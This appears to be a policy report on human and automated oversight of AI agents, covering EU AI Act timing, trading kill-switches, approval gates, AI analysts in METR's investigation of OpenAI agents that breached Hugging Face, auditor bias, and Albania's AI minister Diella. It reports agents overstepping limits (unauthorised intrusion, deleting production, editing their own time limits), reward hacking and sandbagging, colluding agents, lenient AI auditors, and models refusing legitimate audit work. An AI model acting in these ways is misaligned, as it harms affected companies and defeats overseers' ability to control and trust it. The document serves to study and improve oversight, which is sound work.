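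None of these duties applies yet in December 2026. An amendment passed this year postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses in the high-risk areas the Act lists, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety rules, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026. The delay came partly because the technical standards were late, with only one, on quality management, published by October.

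Many agents will fall outside Article 14 even then, because it covers only high-risk systems. The high-risk uses in the European Commission's *AI Act* include sorting job applications, scoring exams and deciding who gets credit. An agent that screens applicants would probably be covered, but one that writes software or books gym classes usually would not. Gardhouse and colleagues also find that most agents count as AI systems under the Act but not necessarily as high-risk ones.

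For the agents it covers, Article 14 fits best when a person receives a recommendation and decides what to do with it. For example, a recruiter can disregard a low score. But if an agent has already rejected the applicants and filled the interview slots, the recruiter may find out too late to override those decisions. An overseer who is aware of automation bias may also still give in to it, and the Article does not specify how well an overseer must perform.

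That makes compliance hard to test. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) describes a choice between checklists, which are simple but may not work, and experiments with real overseers in each setting, which take a lot of resources. A checklist can confirm that an approval button exists, while experimenters could plant errors to see whether the person pressing it notices them.

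### Automatic limits in financial trading

Financial regulators had to deal with fast software long before AI agents, and they required automatic checks rather than human approval of every order. In 2010, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted Rule 15c3-5, which applies to brokers with direct access to a market. Their systems must automatically reject orders that would exceed a preset credit or capital limit, and orders that look mistaken because of their price, their size or their similarity to an earlier order. The broker must have direct and exclusive control of these checks.

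The EU's rules for algorithmic trading, in force since 2018, go into more detail. A firm must limit the price, value and volume of its orders and the number of messages it sends. If a trading program repeats a strategy more than a set number of times, the system must switch it off until a designated employee turns it back on. The firm also needs a "kill functionality" that can immediately cancel all its unexecuted orders. If a limit blocks an order that the firm still wants to send, risk staff must check it and a designated person must authorise it, so people spend their time on the exceptions.

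In 2012, the order-routing software of the American firm Knight Capital malfunctioned, and there were no working limits to stop it. While Knight was preparing the software for a new trading programme, a technician forgot to copy the new code to one of eight servers. When the market opened on 1 August, orders reaching that server activated a function that Knight had stopped using years before. The function kept sending orders to the market because it could not detect that the customers' orders had already been filled.

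In about 45 minutes, the software turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades, and Knight lost over $460 million. According to the SEC's 2013 order against the company, an internal system had sent staff 97 emails about the fault before the market opened, but nobody acted on them. While trying to fix the problem, staff made it worse by removing the new code from the seven servers that were working properly.

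The account that collected the unwanted shares had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected that limit to anything that would stop the orders. The account ended up with positions worth more than $6 billion. At the average rate, it would have passed its limit in about a second, too soon for a person to react. Rule 15c3-5 already required automatic limits, and the SEC fined Knight $12 million for breaking it. The case supports using such limits, but it also shows that requiring them does not guarantee that they work.

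An operator could give an AI agent similar limits. For example, an agent that handles refunds might be able to pay up to $200 at a time and $5,000 a day, with no second refund on the same order. If it reached the daily limit, it would stop until an employee had looked at what it was doing. A separate switch would cancel its access to every account at once.

The agent must not be able to change these limits. Passi and Singh describe an early test of The AI Scientist, Sakana AI's system for automating research. When its experiments ran over their time limit, it tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster. Brokers are required to keep exclusive control of their limits, and the same requirement would be just as sensible for limits on AI agents.

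Limits are easier to set in trading than for AI agents because every order has a price and a quantity. Many of an agent's actions have no such measure, and one short email can do more damage than a thousand others. A halt also doesn't undo what has already happened. Knight could cancel orders that had not traded, but it still owned the shares it had bought.

### A short list of actions to approve

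These gaps are the main reason to keep some approval gates. The illustration above can also help an operator decide where to put them. Checking an action is worthwhile if *e* × *d* times the loss from an error exceeds the cost of the check. With an error rate of 0.1%, a $1 check that catches 80% of errors is worthwhile only if the loss exceeds $1,250. If a careful check takes $100 of an engineer's time, the loss has to exceed $125,000. Few of an agent's everyday actions could do that much harm, but deleting a company's customer records could.

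Reversible mistakes matter less because someone can put them right later. A list for a typical company might therefore include:

- deleting data or systems that have no tested backup;
- paying a new recipient more than a set amount;
- sending confidential information outside the company;
- changing or cancelling something that belongs to someone else.

*The EU AI Act is Not Ready for Agents* (Gardhouse and Oueslati, 2026) reports that in December 2025 Amazon's coding agent Kiro deleted a live production environment, the system that customers were using. A gate on deletions is meant for this kind of action. The last item on the list would have covered the agent that removed a stranger from a gym's waitlist. The agent's user would have had no sign that the cancellation was permanent, so a gate that applied only to actions known to be irreversible might have missed it.

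When few of an agent's actions need human approval, reviewers have time to think about each one. If ten actions a day need approval, a reviewer can spend ten minutes on each and finish in under two hours.

Selective review also worked best in an experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, where the best policy let the AI decide when it was confident and left uncertain cases to people. Showing people the AI's prediction in the uncertain cases added almost nothing. *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better*, from Wharton Human AI Research, describes research in which radiologists with an AI tool did about as well as those without it, although the AI alone outperformed roughly three-quarters of them. But for irreversible actions, the size of the possible loss is a safer guide to when human approval is needed than the agent's confidence, since an agent can be confidently wrong about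 what it is deleting.

Mitchell and colleagues suggest that reviewers record their own view before seeing the agent's recommendation, and that they choose between several options instead of just accepting or rejecting one. They cite experiments in which similar measures made people rely less on wrong AI advice, though people may like such systems less. Showing reviewers evidence that the agent did not write would also help. Before a deletion, for example, reviewers could see a list, taken directly from the database, of the customers whose records would be deleted.

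An agent might get around an approval gate by splitting one large action into many small ones, so limits should apply to running totals as well as single actions. Reviewers who see few requests may get out of practice, as the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge warned about automation in general in 1983. Planting test requests among the real ones and having reviewers regularly do the work without the agent would help, and a company can do both more easily when there are only ten real requests a day.

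Reviewers also need the power to refuse. Passi and Singh warn that reviewers without it can become what the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls "moral crumple zones", people who take the blame for failures they could not have prevented. An employee who must clear 500 requests in a morning is in that position, whatever the company's policy on human control. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that companies drop targets that reward fast approval and choose reviewers who do not benefit from the actions they review.

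A short list would not have caught the one-fly shortcut, because averaging the speeds of flies is neither irreversible nor expensive. To find errors like that, someone who knows the method has to read a sample of the agent's records afterwards, perhaps with help from another AI system.

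## AI agents as investigators of other AI agents

Someone who knows the work can check a sample of one agent's records in an afternoon. When hundreds of agents have worked together for days, reading even a useful sample can take longer than the whole investigation, so investigators have started giving the reading to other AI agents. These AI analysts are overseers too, because people rely on their findings to decide what happened and what a company should change.

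### Six days at OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing gained unauthorised access to systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI then let METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, investigate the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI's offices, over three visits between 29 July and 16 August.

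The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, each a record of one agent's actions and written reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged on an unauthorised message board. Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that language models process. *Humans can't fight AI with AI* (Albergotti, 2026) compares the transcripts' total length to that of about 10,000 typical novels. To read them all in six days, each investigator would have had to read the equivalent of more than 500 novels a day.

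The investigators therefore gave most of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. These agents, which often managed large teams of sub-agents, searched the transcripts for patterns and picked out a small number of passages for a person to read. The work used roughly $400,000 of free computing credit from OpenAI, which also raised the processing limit from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute.

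The analysts produced well over a thousand pages. The investigators tried to spot-check them, but a single message or line of reasoning was hard to interpret without a lot of context, and the analysts' reports were often hard to follow. So the investigators had to accept much of what the analysts told them.

### What the AI analysts got wrong

Some of the analysts' errors were ordinary. One missed a large amount of data while preparing a figure, and another described nonexistent differences between two datasets. The investigators took some time to notice. METR believes that a reasonable human researcher with similar instructions and enough time would have avoided most of the analysts' errors. But people could not have done a similar investigation in six days without AI.

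The analysts also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript they were reading. One of them described a malicious and deceptive act without making clear that it was either. When the investigators had another analyst review the episode, it replied that the original account might have overstated the concern, partly because the agent had received approval "from the board". This was the message board the agents were using to coordinate the attack, so the approval came from other participants in it.

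The review therefore made the account less accurate. Both analysts ran on the same model, and analysts that share a model often make correlated errors. A reviewer running on a different model might have caught the problem, but METR does not report trying one on this episode.

In a transcript, an agent explains each step from its own point of view, which may be why a model that reads millions of tokens of transcript picks up the agent's assumptions. Deception is another possibility. METR saw no sign that either analyst was lying, but could not rule out that GPT-5.6 Sol had misled the investigators elsewhere. GPT-5.6 Sol was also among the models under investigation, and it produced 122 of the 1,196 transcripts in the last and largest dataset. METR worried that reading about agents that colluded might make an analyst more likely to collude with them.

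METR suspects that the analysts were too charitable about the agents' deceptions, but also that they may have exaggerated how impressive and well coordinated the agents were. Readers therefore cannot correct for the bias just by assuming that the agents behaved worse than the analysts reported.

Ryan Greenblatt, the Redwood contractor, did most of the transcript analysis and half-jokingly called it a "slop-vestigation". He noted that the AI analysts were about as capable as the agents they examined. Sloan points out in *digital pantograph* that delegating the reading has another drawback, since people who read documents themselves come up with new questions. An AI analyst may answer the question an investigator asks without revealing that a different one would have been more useful.

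Software can catch some errors, such as inaccurate quotations, in seconds. *Insights Generator* (2026) describes a system that analyses large sets of agent transcripts and cites its evidence. On two of the test sets, all 951 transcripts it cited existed, but only 62% and 41% of its quotations matched the originals word for word. Checking quotations would not have caught the mistake about the message board, because an analyst can quote an approval accurately and still be wrong to treat it as an excuse.

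### How far this resembles capture

Human inspectors sometimes come to favour the companies they inspect, which economists call capture. An auditor who depends on a company for future work has a reason to be lenient. The blog post *Who Audits the Auditors?* cites a field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat that found environmental audit reports were less reliable when companies chose and paid their own auditors.

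The post also describes a test of whether one AI system can talk another out of an objection. In 150 borderline cases, an AI "actor" made a decision with some supporting evidence, but not enough to satisfy the policy. In one case, a model had passed its overall launch threshold but did poorly for some small-business customers. An AI auditor first gave a private verdict, and in most versions of the test, the actor could then reply before the auditor gave its final verdict.

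The auditors usually noticed the gap in the evidence. But in 12% of cases they went from objecting to approving, sometimes with caveats, although the actor had supplied no new evidence. Reminding the auditors to stay independent and rely on evidence reduced this to 4%. The auditors wrongly approved none of the 25 cases in which the actor could not reply. With so few cases, a true error rate of up to about 12% could produce the same result, so the test is only weak evidence that the replies caused the wrong approvals.

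Captured inspectors and GPT-5.6 Sol both ended up accepting the other side's account, but for different reasons. A captured inspector usually has something to gain, such as a fee, a friendship or a later job. As far as anyone knows, GPT-5.6 Sol gained nothing from its charitable reports, so changing who pays the inspector or banning later jobs in the industry would not have helped. Bringing in a new analyst may not help either, because it would have to read the same persuasive transcript. The reviewer that cited the board's approval was more lenient than the analyst whose work it was checking.

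Investigators can, however, run tests on an AI analyst that would be impossible with a person. They could give one instance the full transcript, including the agent's reasoning, and another only the agent's actions. If the instance that saw the reasoning was consistently more lenient, the investigators would know that the agents' explanations were influencing the verdicts. The reasoning can also contain the best evidence of intent, so they would still need both versions.

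*Who Audits the Auditors?* suggests a rule for auditors that hear from the party they are auditing. If an auditor objects that a requirement is unmet, it may approve only after receiving evidence that meets the requirement or explaining why it does not apply. Under this rule, the board's approval would have counted only if the board had authority to give it. The post acknowledges that the rule is strict, because a better argument about the same facts can be a good reason to change one's mind.

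### A test on labelled transcripts

METR had no answer key for the Hugging Face transcripts, so it could not calculate how often its analysts were wrong. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) measured error rates on MALT, an older METR collection of records of AI agents doing software and research tasks. Human reviewers had labelled a subset of the records for misconduct.

Hall and Thompson tested five models as auditors: GPT-5, GPT-5 nano, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. They looked especially for two kinds of misconduct, reward hacking and sandbagging. Reward hacking means cheating on a task to get a high score. For example, OpenAI's o3 was supposed to solve a programming problem but changed the scoring function so that it always gave a pass. Sandbagging means deliberately performing below one's ability, for example to hide a dangerous skill.

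An auditor can catch more misconduct by flagging transcripts on weaker suspicion, but it then also flags more innocent ones. Hall and Thompson therefore compared the auditors at a false-positive rate of 5%, where each wrongly flagged one in 20 innocent transcripts. At that rate, the strongest auditors caught nearly all of the reward hacking and around 80% of the sandbagging.

The figure for sandbagging may not apply to agents that sandbag on their own initiative. Researchers typically produced the sandbagging cases by telling a model to sabotage its task and then editing the instruction out of its reasoning. An agent with its own motive might write different reasoning or not write its motive down.

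Two newer models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5, refused to label the transcripts. Hall and Thompson suspect a different prompt would have worked, but they kept close to METR's original wording so they could compare results. Others have had the same problem. *Audit tools of the trade* (2026) lost some of its planned comparisons because GPT-5.6 refused to act as an auditor. According to the blogger Jacen (2026), Hugging Face could not use mainstream commercial models to analyse the attack logs because the models' safety guardrails blocked the work.

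An AI auditor might refuse a job because the evidence describes wrongdoing. A human auditor might also turn down a job, but rarely for that reason. Developers train models to refuse requests that involve cyberattacks or deception, and an investigator's request contains much of the same material as an attacker's. An organisation that plans to use AI auditors in an emergency should therefore find out in advance whether they will do the work.

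### Why most alarms are false

The usefulness of an auditor's flags depends on how common misconduct is. Suppose an auditor catches 80% of misconduct and wrongly flags 5% of innocent transcripts. If an operator has one million transcripts and 0.1% of them contain misconduct, the auditor catches 800 of the 1,000 bad transcripts but also flags 49,950 of the 999,000 innocent ones. The operator receives 50,750 flags, and only about one in 63 is correct.

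If a person needs ten minutes to check each flag, checking them all takes about 8,500 hours, more than four years of full-time work. Even then, 200 bad transcripts remain among the 949,250 that the auditor did not flag. The table shows how the results change with the share of bad transcripts.

| Share of transcripts that are bad | Bad transcripts caught | Innocent transcripts flagged | Share of flags that are correct | Bad transcripts missed |
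|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 80,000 | 45,000 | 64% | 20,000 |
| 1% | 8,000 | 49,500 | 14% | 2,000 |
| 0.1% | 800 | 49,950 | 1.6% | 200 |

In general, if a fraction *π* of transcripts is bad, and the auditor flags a fraction *s* of the bad ones and *f* of the innocent ones, the share of flags that are correct is:

*πs* / (*πs* + (1 − *π*)*f*)

When misconduct is rare, the false-positive rate matters most. Raising the share of misconduct caught from 80% to 100% in the example would add only 200 correct flags. If the share caught stayed at 80%, the false-positive rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.08% for half of the flags to be correct.

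Hall and Thompson conclude that the auditors they tested are not practical where an operator has to catch nearly every case, but are extremely useful for estimating how common misconduct is. An estimate of prevalence does not require every verdict to be right. If the auditor flags a fraction *q* of all transcripts, and its error rates are known, the share of bad transcripts is:

*π* = (*q* − *f*) / (*s* − *f*)

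In the example, *q* is 5.075%, which gives (0.05075 − 0.05) / (0.8 − 0.05), or 0.1%. The formula works well when misconduct is common, but when misconduct is rare, the result depends heavily on the exact value of *f*. If the true false-positive rate were 4.9% instead of 5%, the same number of flags would mean that 0.23% of transcripts were bad, more than twice as many. At 5.1%, the formula would give a negative number.

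For rare misconduct, it is safer to have people read a random sample of the flags. Suppose they read 1,000 flags, which takes one person about a month, and find 16 real cases. That suggests about 810 real cases among all the flags, and about 1,000 in total if the auditor catches 80%. Allowing for chance in the sample, the total is probably between 600 and 1,600. If they had read 1,000 transcripts at random without an auditor, they would have expected to find one case and would have learned much less, because real cases are about 16 times more common among the flags than among all transcripts.

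An operator can use an estimate like this to judge whether a problem is getting worse or whether an update helped, but it does not identify the 200 bad transcripts the auditor missed. Leaving them unidentified would be acceptable if the misconduct were cheating on internal tests, but not if each case might be an agent breaking into another company's systems.

A second auditor could recheck the flags. If it had the same error rates and made its errors independently, it would reduce the 50,750 flags to about 3,140, of which one in five would be correct. It would also reject 160 of the 800 real cases. But two models are likely to wrongly flag many of the same transcripts, so more false alarms would remain.

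Developers can also try to train better auditors. Rosu and Wang (2026), in *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, trained auditors to question other models and discover hidden behaviours, but the obvious ways of rewarding them backfired. When the reward depended on how concerning the findings looked, the auditors learned to manufacture alarming ones. Having a judge compare two investigations of the same model worked better. To keep false positives low, the researchers also had to include models without hidden behaviours, which made up half of the training cases in their best version.

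### Leniency towards related models

GPT-5.6 Sol analysed transcripts from OpenAI models, so a bias in favour of related models would have helped the agents under investigation. Hall and Thompson have only begun to study this bias in auditors, and most of the existing evidence comes from models grading written answers. The bias is hard to measure because a model that prefers its own answers may be right that they are better.

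Researchers can separate a model's bias toward its own answers from the quality of those answers by comparing how different judges rank the same answer. If other models rank an answer fifth on average and the model that wrote it ranks it third, the two-place difference cannot come from the answer's quality. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) used this method in *The Judge Is Not Impartial* with eight models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. Each model answered 620 medical questions from doctors, then ranked all eight answers to each question without knowing which model had written them. On average, a model ranked its own answer 1.22 places higher than the other models did, and all eight models showed the bias. Revealing which model wrote each answer slightly weakened the bias, so hiding names is not a solution.

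The bias extends to other models in the same family, meaning models from the same developer or series. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) compared four families of open-weight models and had no model judge its own answers. An answer received 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points more support from a judge in the same family as the model that wrote it than from the other judges.

Awuni and colleagues also show that simply comparing a judge's support for its own model family with its support for other families can mislead. With the answers held constant, the Qwen and Yi models had the same bias toward their own family, 7.6 points. The simpler comparison made Qwen seem biased by 16 points, because it wrote the best answers, and Yi seem unbiased, because it wrote the worst.

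Familiarity may explain much of the effect. Judges predicted text from their own family more easily, and adjusting for this reduced Awuni and colleagues' estimate of the family effect by 61%. If that explanation is right, a judge can favour a related model without recognising it or intending to help it.

Clear criteria do not remove self-preference bias. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) asked models whether programs would pass specific tests, a question a computer could settle. When a program had failed a test, GPT-5 was 20 times more likely to say it had passed if GPT-5 had written the program than if an unrelated model had. This ratio overstates the problem, because 97% of GPT-5's verdicts were correct. The ratio was about 1.7 to 1.8 for two Claude models, and some other models showed no clear bias. In another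 experiment, a majority vote among judges from five model families reduced the bias but did not eliminate it.

The measurement closest to auditing is in *INFUSE* (2026), a test of whether hidden malicious instructions can take control of AI agents. Three AI models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, judged which agents had been compromised in the same 2,996 runs. GPT-4o-mini reported fewer compromised agents than the other two judges among those running on GPT models, and more among the rest. The difference amounted to 2.4 percentage points of leniency towards GPT models.

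Other results show little or no bias of this kind. *Play Favorites* (2025) found that Claude and GPT judges gave higher scores to their own families, but Llama and Mistral judges did not. In *Mind the Gap* (2026), a judge from the same family as the agent it assessed was sometimes harsher than a panel from other families. It marked 164 of the agent's 1,121 statements incorrect, compared with the panel's 57, but it also marked more statements correct.

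Family bias is therefore common but not universal, and it was small in the one test on agent runs. But even a small bias can spoil an estimate of prevalence. If an auditor flagged one company's agents 2.4 percentage points less often than another's for the same conduct, the gap would be 24 times as large as the 0.1% of bad transcripts in the example. Such an auditor could still detect changes in one company's agents over time, but it would be a poor basis for comparing the two companies.

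The way an operator presents the evidence can affect an AI investigator's judgment. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) tested how ten models rated the risk or correctness of actions. A model was more lenient when the action appeared as its own earlier turn in the conversation than when a user presented the same action in a new conversation. In one setting, this made a model five times more likely to approve code influenced by a malicious instruction. Simply telling the model that it had written the code had little effect.

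An operator can avoid that problem by starting every review in a new conversation instead of asking an agent to check its work at the end of a session, which takes almost no extra effort. An auditor from another model family may help further. In *Chain-of-Models* (2026), misleading appeals to authority reduced a Qwen model's accuracy on factual questions to 66.5%. A Qwen auditor raised it to 74%, and GPT-4o did better than the Qwen auditor on three of the four kinds of misleading cue.

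### Who controls the evidence and the analyst

METR took no payment from OpenAI, but OpenAI supplied the transcripts, the analyst model and the computing credit, and METR could investigate only what OpenAI had agreed to. They agreed on seven questions about the agents and the incident, including one OpenAI had asked to add. They excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation and its plans to prevent a recurrence. The investigators also could not question the main model involved, which OpenAI said it had withdrawn from its own researchers too.

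OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report, apart from a general description of the scope and terms. The investigators' private report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI limited the public version to 30. METR states that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing else important to the report's conclusions.

Some of these terms are reasonable for a company with trade secrets, and OpenAI was more cooperative than the original agreement required. It had planned a single two-day visit but invited the investigators back twice. On the first two visits they worked with about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the attack. After they pointed out gaps, OpenAI provided the larger set of 1,196.

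The investigators tested whether their transcripts were complete by picking 100 messages from the board at random and looking for the action that had produced each one. They concluded that the agents in the transcripts accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity. A check like this works even when there is far too much evidence to read.

METR wants companies to keep inviting outsiders in after serious incidents, and it acknowledges that this affected some of its decisions about drafting and redaction, although it stands by its conclusions. Sampling cannot remove this kind of pressure. Auditors whom companies choose and pay face a similar pressure, though METR depended on future access rather than a fee.

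Singh (2026) argues in *Detecting AI Agent Failures Is Not Enough to Govern Them* that evaluators need enough time to verify evidence, permission to examine the company's decisions as well as the agents' behaviour, and access that continues even if their findings are unwelcome. By September, OpenAI and Anthropic had promised outside evaluators access comparable to employees'. OpenAI had also supported a provision for mandatory independent verification in the FRONTIER Act, a bill in the US Congress. A legal right of access would protect evaluators better than a promise, because a company that disliked their report could not refuse to have them back.

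A legal right to see the transcripts would not guarantee investigators a suitable model to analyse them. METR's work initially ran into filters that block cybersecurity requests, and only OpenAI could provide GPT-5.6 Sol without them. A rival company's model might be less lenient towards OpenAI's agents, but it could refuse the task, and OpenAI might object to sending confidential transcripts to a competitor. According to Jacen, Hugging Face used GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Investigators can run such a model on their own computers, so no company can withdraw it or see what they ask, but it may be less capable than the agents it has to analyse.

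Whichever model they use as the analyst, investigators can test it for leniency by planting known cases of misconduct, as employers can with human reviewers. The planted transcripts should show similar misconduct by agents from several model families. If the analyst missed 10% of the misconduct by other companies' agents and 30% of the misconduct by agents from its own family, the investigators would know to use a different analyst or read more of that family's transcripts themselves.

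## Albania's AI minister

The AI analysts in METR's investigation reported to people, who could reject the analysts' findings. In September 2025, Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, announced a more powerful role for an AI system called Diella, which he presented as a cabinet minister that would oversee public procurement, through which the state buys everything from road repairs to computers. Fifteen months later, Diella helps citizens obtain documents, but there seems to be no public record of a tender that it has evaluated or awarded.

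### The appointment

Diella began in January 2025 as a chatbot on e-Albania, the government's website for public services. The National Agency for the Information Society (AKSHI) built it with technology from Microsoft and OpenAI, according to *Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción* (Pérez, 2026). When Rama announced the new cabinet on 11 September 2025, he promised that Diella would make public tenders "100% free of corruption". It was to assess every bid independently and objectively, according to *Albania Appoints First AI-Created Government Minister* (2025), by the law firm Akin Gump.

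Article 3 of President Bajram Begaj's decree naming Rama as prime minister gives Rama direct responsibility for Diella, Tirana Times (2025) reported. Further decrees appointed the human ministers and created a virtual ministry, according to Albanian Times' *President signs decrees for Rama’s new cabinet and virtual minister*.

Albania's constitution lets anyone eligible for parliament become a minister, and only citizens are eligible. Diella's appointment is hard to reconcile with that rule if Diella is a minister in the constitutional sense. The appointment is easier to defend if Diella is a tool for which Rama is responsible, but then the title gives Rama no powers he didn't already have.

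The opposition appealed to the Constitutional Court over who would be accountable for the system's decisions, according to Arab News' *Experts question Albania’s AI-generated minister*. The court does not seem to have published a judgment. Parliament hardly discussed the question. On 18 September, Rama's government played a video in which Diella's avatar, a woman in traditional dress, addressed the chamber. Opposition members shouted and banged on their desks, and the speaker stopped the debate after 25 minutes. The governing Socialists then approved the cabinet with 82 votes, while the opposition did not vote.

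### What Diella does so far

In late 2025, Rama expected AI to handle 95% of the procurement process and the system to be fully operational by the end of 2026, Tirfax News reported. By mid-May 2026, nobody had started building it. According to the Albanian Government's transcript of a press conference, experts had written 450 pages of technical specifications, and the World Bank had just approved them. Rama said the country was now ready to build the system and gave a looser deadline of the end of the government's current mandate.

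The plan covers nearly every stage of a contract. The system would research the market, help write the technical specifications, calculate the maximum price, evaluate the bids and monitor the winner's work. It would take a company's records directly from more than 40 public registries, so the company wouldn't have to collect certificates and no official could tamper with them on the way.

On 17 November 2026, the government presented a new model of centralised procurement, with a video message from Diella's avatar. According to JavaNews.al's *Më pak burokraci* (2026), the message said that Diella had handled more than 3 million interactions since January 2025 and helped with over 160,000 electronically sealed documents. These figures concern e-Albania, not tenders. A new version, 4.0, had been running for 17 days. Citizens can now describe a request in ordinary language, and the system opens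 the right service and helps them complete the steps, which makes Diella more of an AI agent than the original chatbot was.

Reports of the same event describe the procurement role mostly in the future tense. According to the headline of 24 Orë's *Modeli i Prokurimeve të Përqendruara*, Diella oversees the process, which will cut costs and bureaucracy. Kokonozi (2026), in *Prokurimet publike me asistent të ri virtual*, reports that a second virtual assistant for procurement, called Gjoni, is due soon.

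In a separate reform, the government has already moved tenders from ministries to the Central Purchasing Operator, a specialised body staffed by people. If corruption falls in the next year or two, this reform is a more likely cause than Diella.

It will also be difficult to tell whether corruption has fallen. At the May press conference, Rama cited the share of contracts with only one bidder, a measure of competition on which Albania already does well. Its share was 23.5%, compared with an EU average of 32.3%. But a group that rigs a tender can have a friendly company submit a losing bid, so that the tender has two bidders and looks more competitive.

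### The inquiry into AKSHI

In December 2025, Albania's special anti-corruption prosecutors, known as SPAK, placed AKSHI's director and deputy director under house arrest. The prosecutors suspect them of belonging to a criminal group that systematically manipulated the agency's tenders, according to Tirana Times. IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026), which summarises findings by the Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project, a network of investigative journalists, reports that prosecutors allege the officials took kickbacks, some as cash in wine boxes. It also reports that a court has ordered the seizure of more than €40 million in assets.

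As of August 2026, prosecutors had charged the two officials and two owners of technology companies but had not indicted anyone. The tenders under suspicion did not include Diella's development, so the case is not evidence that anyone has corrupted Diella. It matters because AKSHI controls Diella, and the allegations concern the kind of decision that the government wants Diella to make.

An AI evaluator might have prevented some of what prosecutors allege, since an official who doesn't score bids can't sell a high score. It would have done less about the alleged threats, because an impartial evaluator doesn't help a company that is too frightened to bid or appeal. Prosecutors suspect that someone kidnapped a technology entrepreneur in 2025 and threatened to kill him unless he withdrew appeals against more than a dozen AKSHI tenders.

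The government has since restructured AKSHI, which now works alongside a new state-owned company, Albanian Digital Solutions. The company is meant to attract the best specialists by paying more than private employers do. Higher pay may make bribes less tempting, but it doesn't determine who may change Diella's instructions or who must be told when they change.

### A person in office and software in office

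A recent case involving a human minister in Albania offers a comparison. A special court suspended Belinda Balluku, then deputy prime minister and infrastructure minister, during a corruption investigation. The Constitutional Court reinstated her until it could rule on the suspension, according to Albanian Daily News' *CC Reinstates Belinda Balluku as Deputy Prime Minister and Minister of Infrastructure*. A successor took over as deputy prime minister in March 2026, and by October Balluku faced corruption charges, Tirana Times reported. The process was slow and politically contested, but at each step a court or a politician had a particular person to suspend, reinstate, replace or charge.

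| Question | A human minister | Diella |
|---|---|---|
| Can parliament question it? | Yes, ministers must answer members' questions | It can generate answers, but only Rama and officials can explain the government's choices |
| Can anyone dismiss it? | Yes, and the minister loses the job | The operator can switch it off or replace it, at no cost to the software |
| Can a court punish it? | Yes | No, though a court can punish people who misuse it |
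| Can voters remove it? | Indirectly, by voting out the governing majority | Indirectly, in the same way |
| Can someone secretly change how it decides? | By bribes, threats or orders, which the minister may refuse or later reveal | By editing its instructions, data or model, which it may have no means to notice |

Having an AI minister changes voting the least, because Albanians don't directly elect their human ministers either. For questioning, dismissal and punishment, Article 3 of the decree makes Rama the substitute, since he can answer in parliament and lose his office. Someone is therefore accountable, but a prime minister is responsible for the whole government and can't know why one company lost a tender for school desks. Normally, a human minister under him would be responsible for knowing that.

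The last row shows the most serious difference. A minister who receives an improper order can refuse it, leak it or testify about it years later, whereas software has no career to protect and no reason to keep a private copy of its old instructions. AKSHI reports directly to Rama, as Nicole Anliker of the Swiss newspaper *Neue Zürcher Zeitung* notes, so the person who answers for Diella also directs the agency that can alter it.

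Even routine updates make it unclear what parliament approved. Diella was at version 2.0 when it joined the cabinet and is now at version 4.0, apparently without a new decree or vote. Human ministers also change their minds in office, but an update can quickly replace the system behind Diella while the name stays the same. The operator could also change Diella's face. The actor Anila Bisha has sued the government, alleging that it used her face and voice for the minister without permission, which the government denies.

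### Whether software can end bribery

The best argument for Diella is that software takes no bribes. It also has no relatives who need jobs or could be threatened. It can keep a record of each step, and an auditor can run the same bids again, or swap the names of two companies and check whether the scores stay the same. A human official can't be tested this way, because they can't forget a tender and judge it afresh. These are large advantages in a country where prosecutors accuse officials of selling contracts.

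They depend on the people who configure the system. Suppose a tender gives 60 points for price and 40 for quality. The lowest bid gets all 60 price points, and higher bids get proportionally fewer. Company A offers to repair a road for €1.8 million and company B for €2 million. An honest evaluation rates A's quality at 80% and B's at 85%.

| | Price points | Quality points | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
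| Company A | 60 | 32 | 92 |
| Company B, honest evaluation | 54 | 34 | 88 |
| Company B, after a hidden instruction | 54 | 38.8 | 92.8 |

Company A should win. But suppose B bribes a technician to add an instruction that gives extra credit to companies with many previous state contracts, which B has. The software follows its instructions exactly, so B's quality rating rises from 85% to 97%, and B wins by 0.8 points.

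Repeating the evaluation would not expose the fraud, because the same instructions produce the same scores, provided that a language model's version and settings also stay fixed. Swapping the companies' names would not expose it either, because the instruction refers to previous contracts. An auditor would have to compare the instructions with the published criteria, or ask a competent person to rate the two proposals without seeing the scores.

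A corrupt company could also gain more by bribing the technician than by bribing an official. A bribe to one evaluator usually buys one tender, while a hidden instruction affects every tender until someone finds it, much as one software release affected thousands of Waymo's cars. Automation probably reduces the number of people worth bribing and raises the value of each. But an instruction leaves a trace if the log is outside the technician's control, while a private conversation may not.

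Other people would also still be worth bribing. If Diella takes its facts from more than 40 registries, a clerk who alters one entry can disqualify an honest company or qualify a dishonest one. The person who decides what the state needs to buy can also make the evaluation irrelevant by writing a request that only one company can satisfy.

The government could make hidden changes much harder by publishing the evaluation instructions before bids open and requiring a second body to approve every change. That body could also keep its own copy of the log, as the organisations did in Hyland-Wood and colleagues' simulated town. The procurement authority, the audit office and the bidders' association might fill that role. Rama has promised that every step will be traceable, but as of August the government had not fully explained how Diella would oversee tenders.

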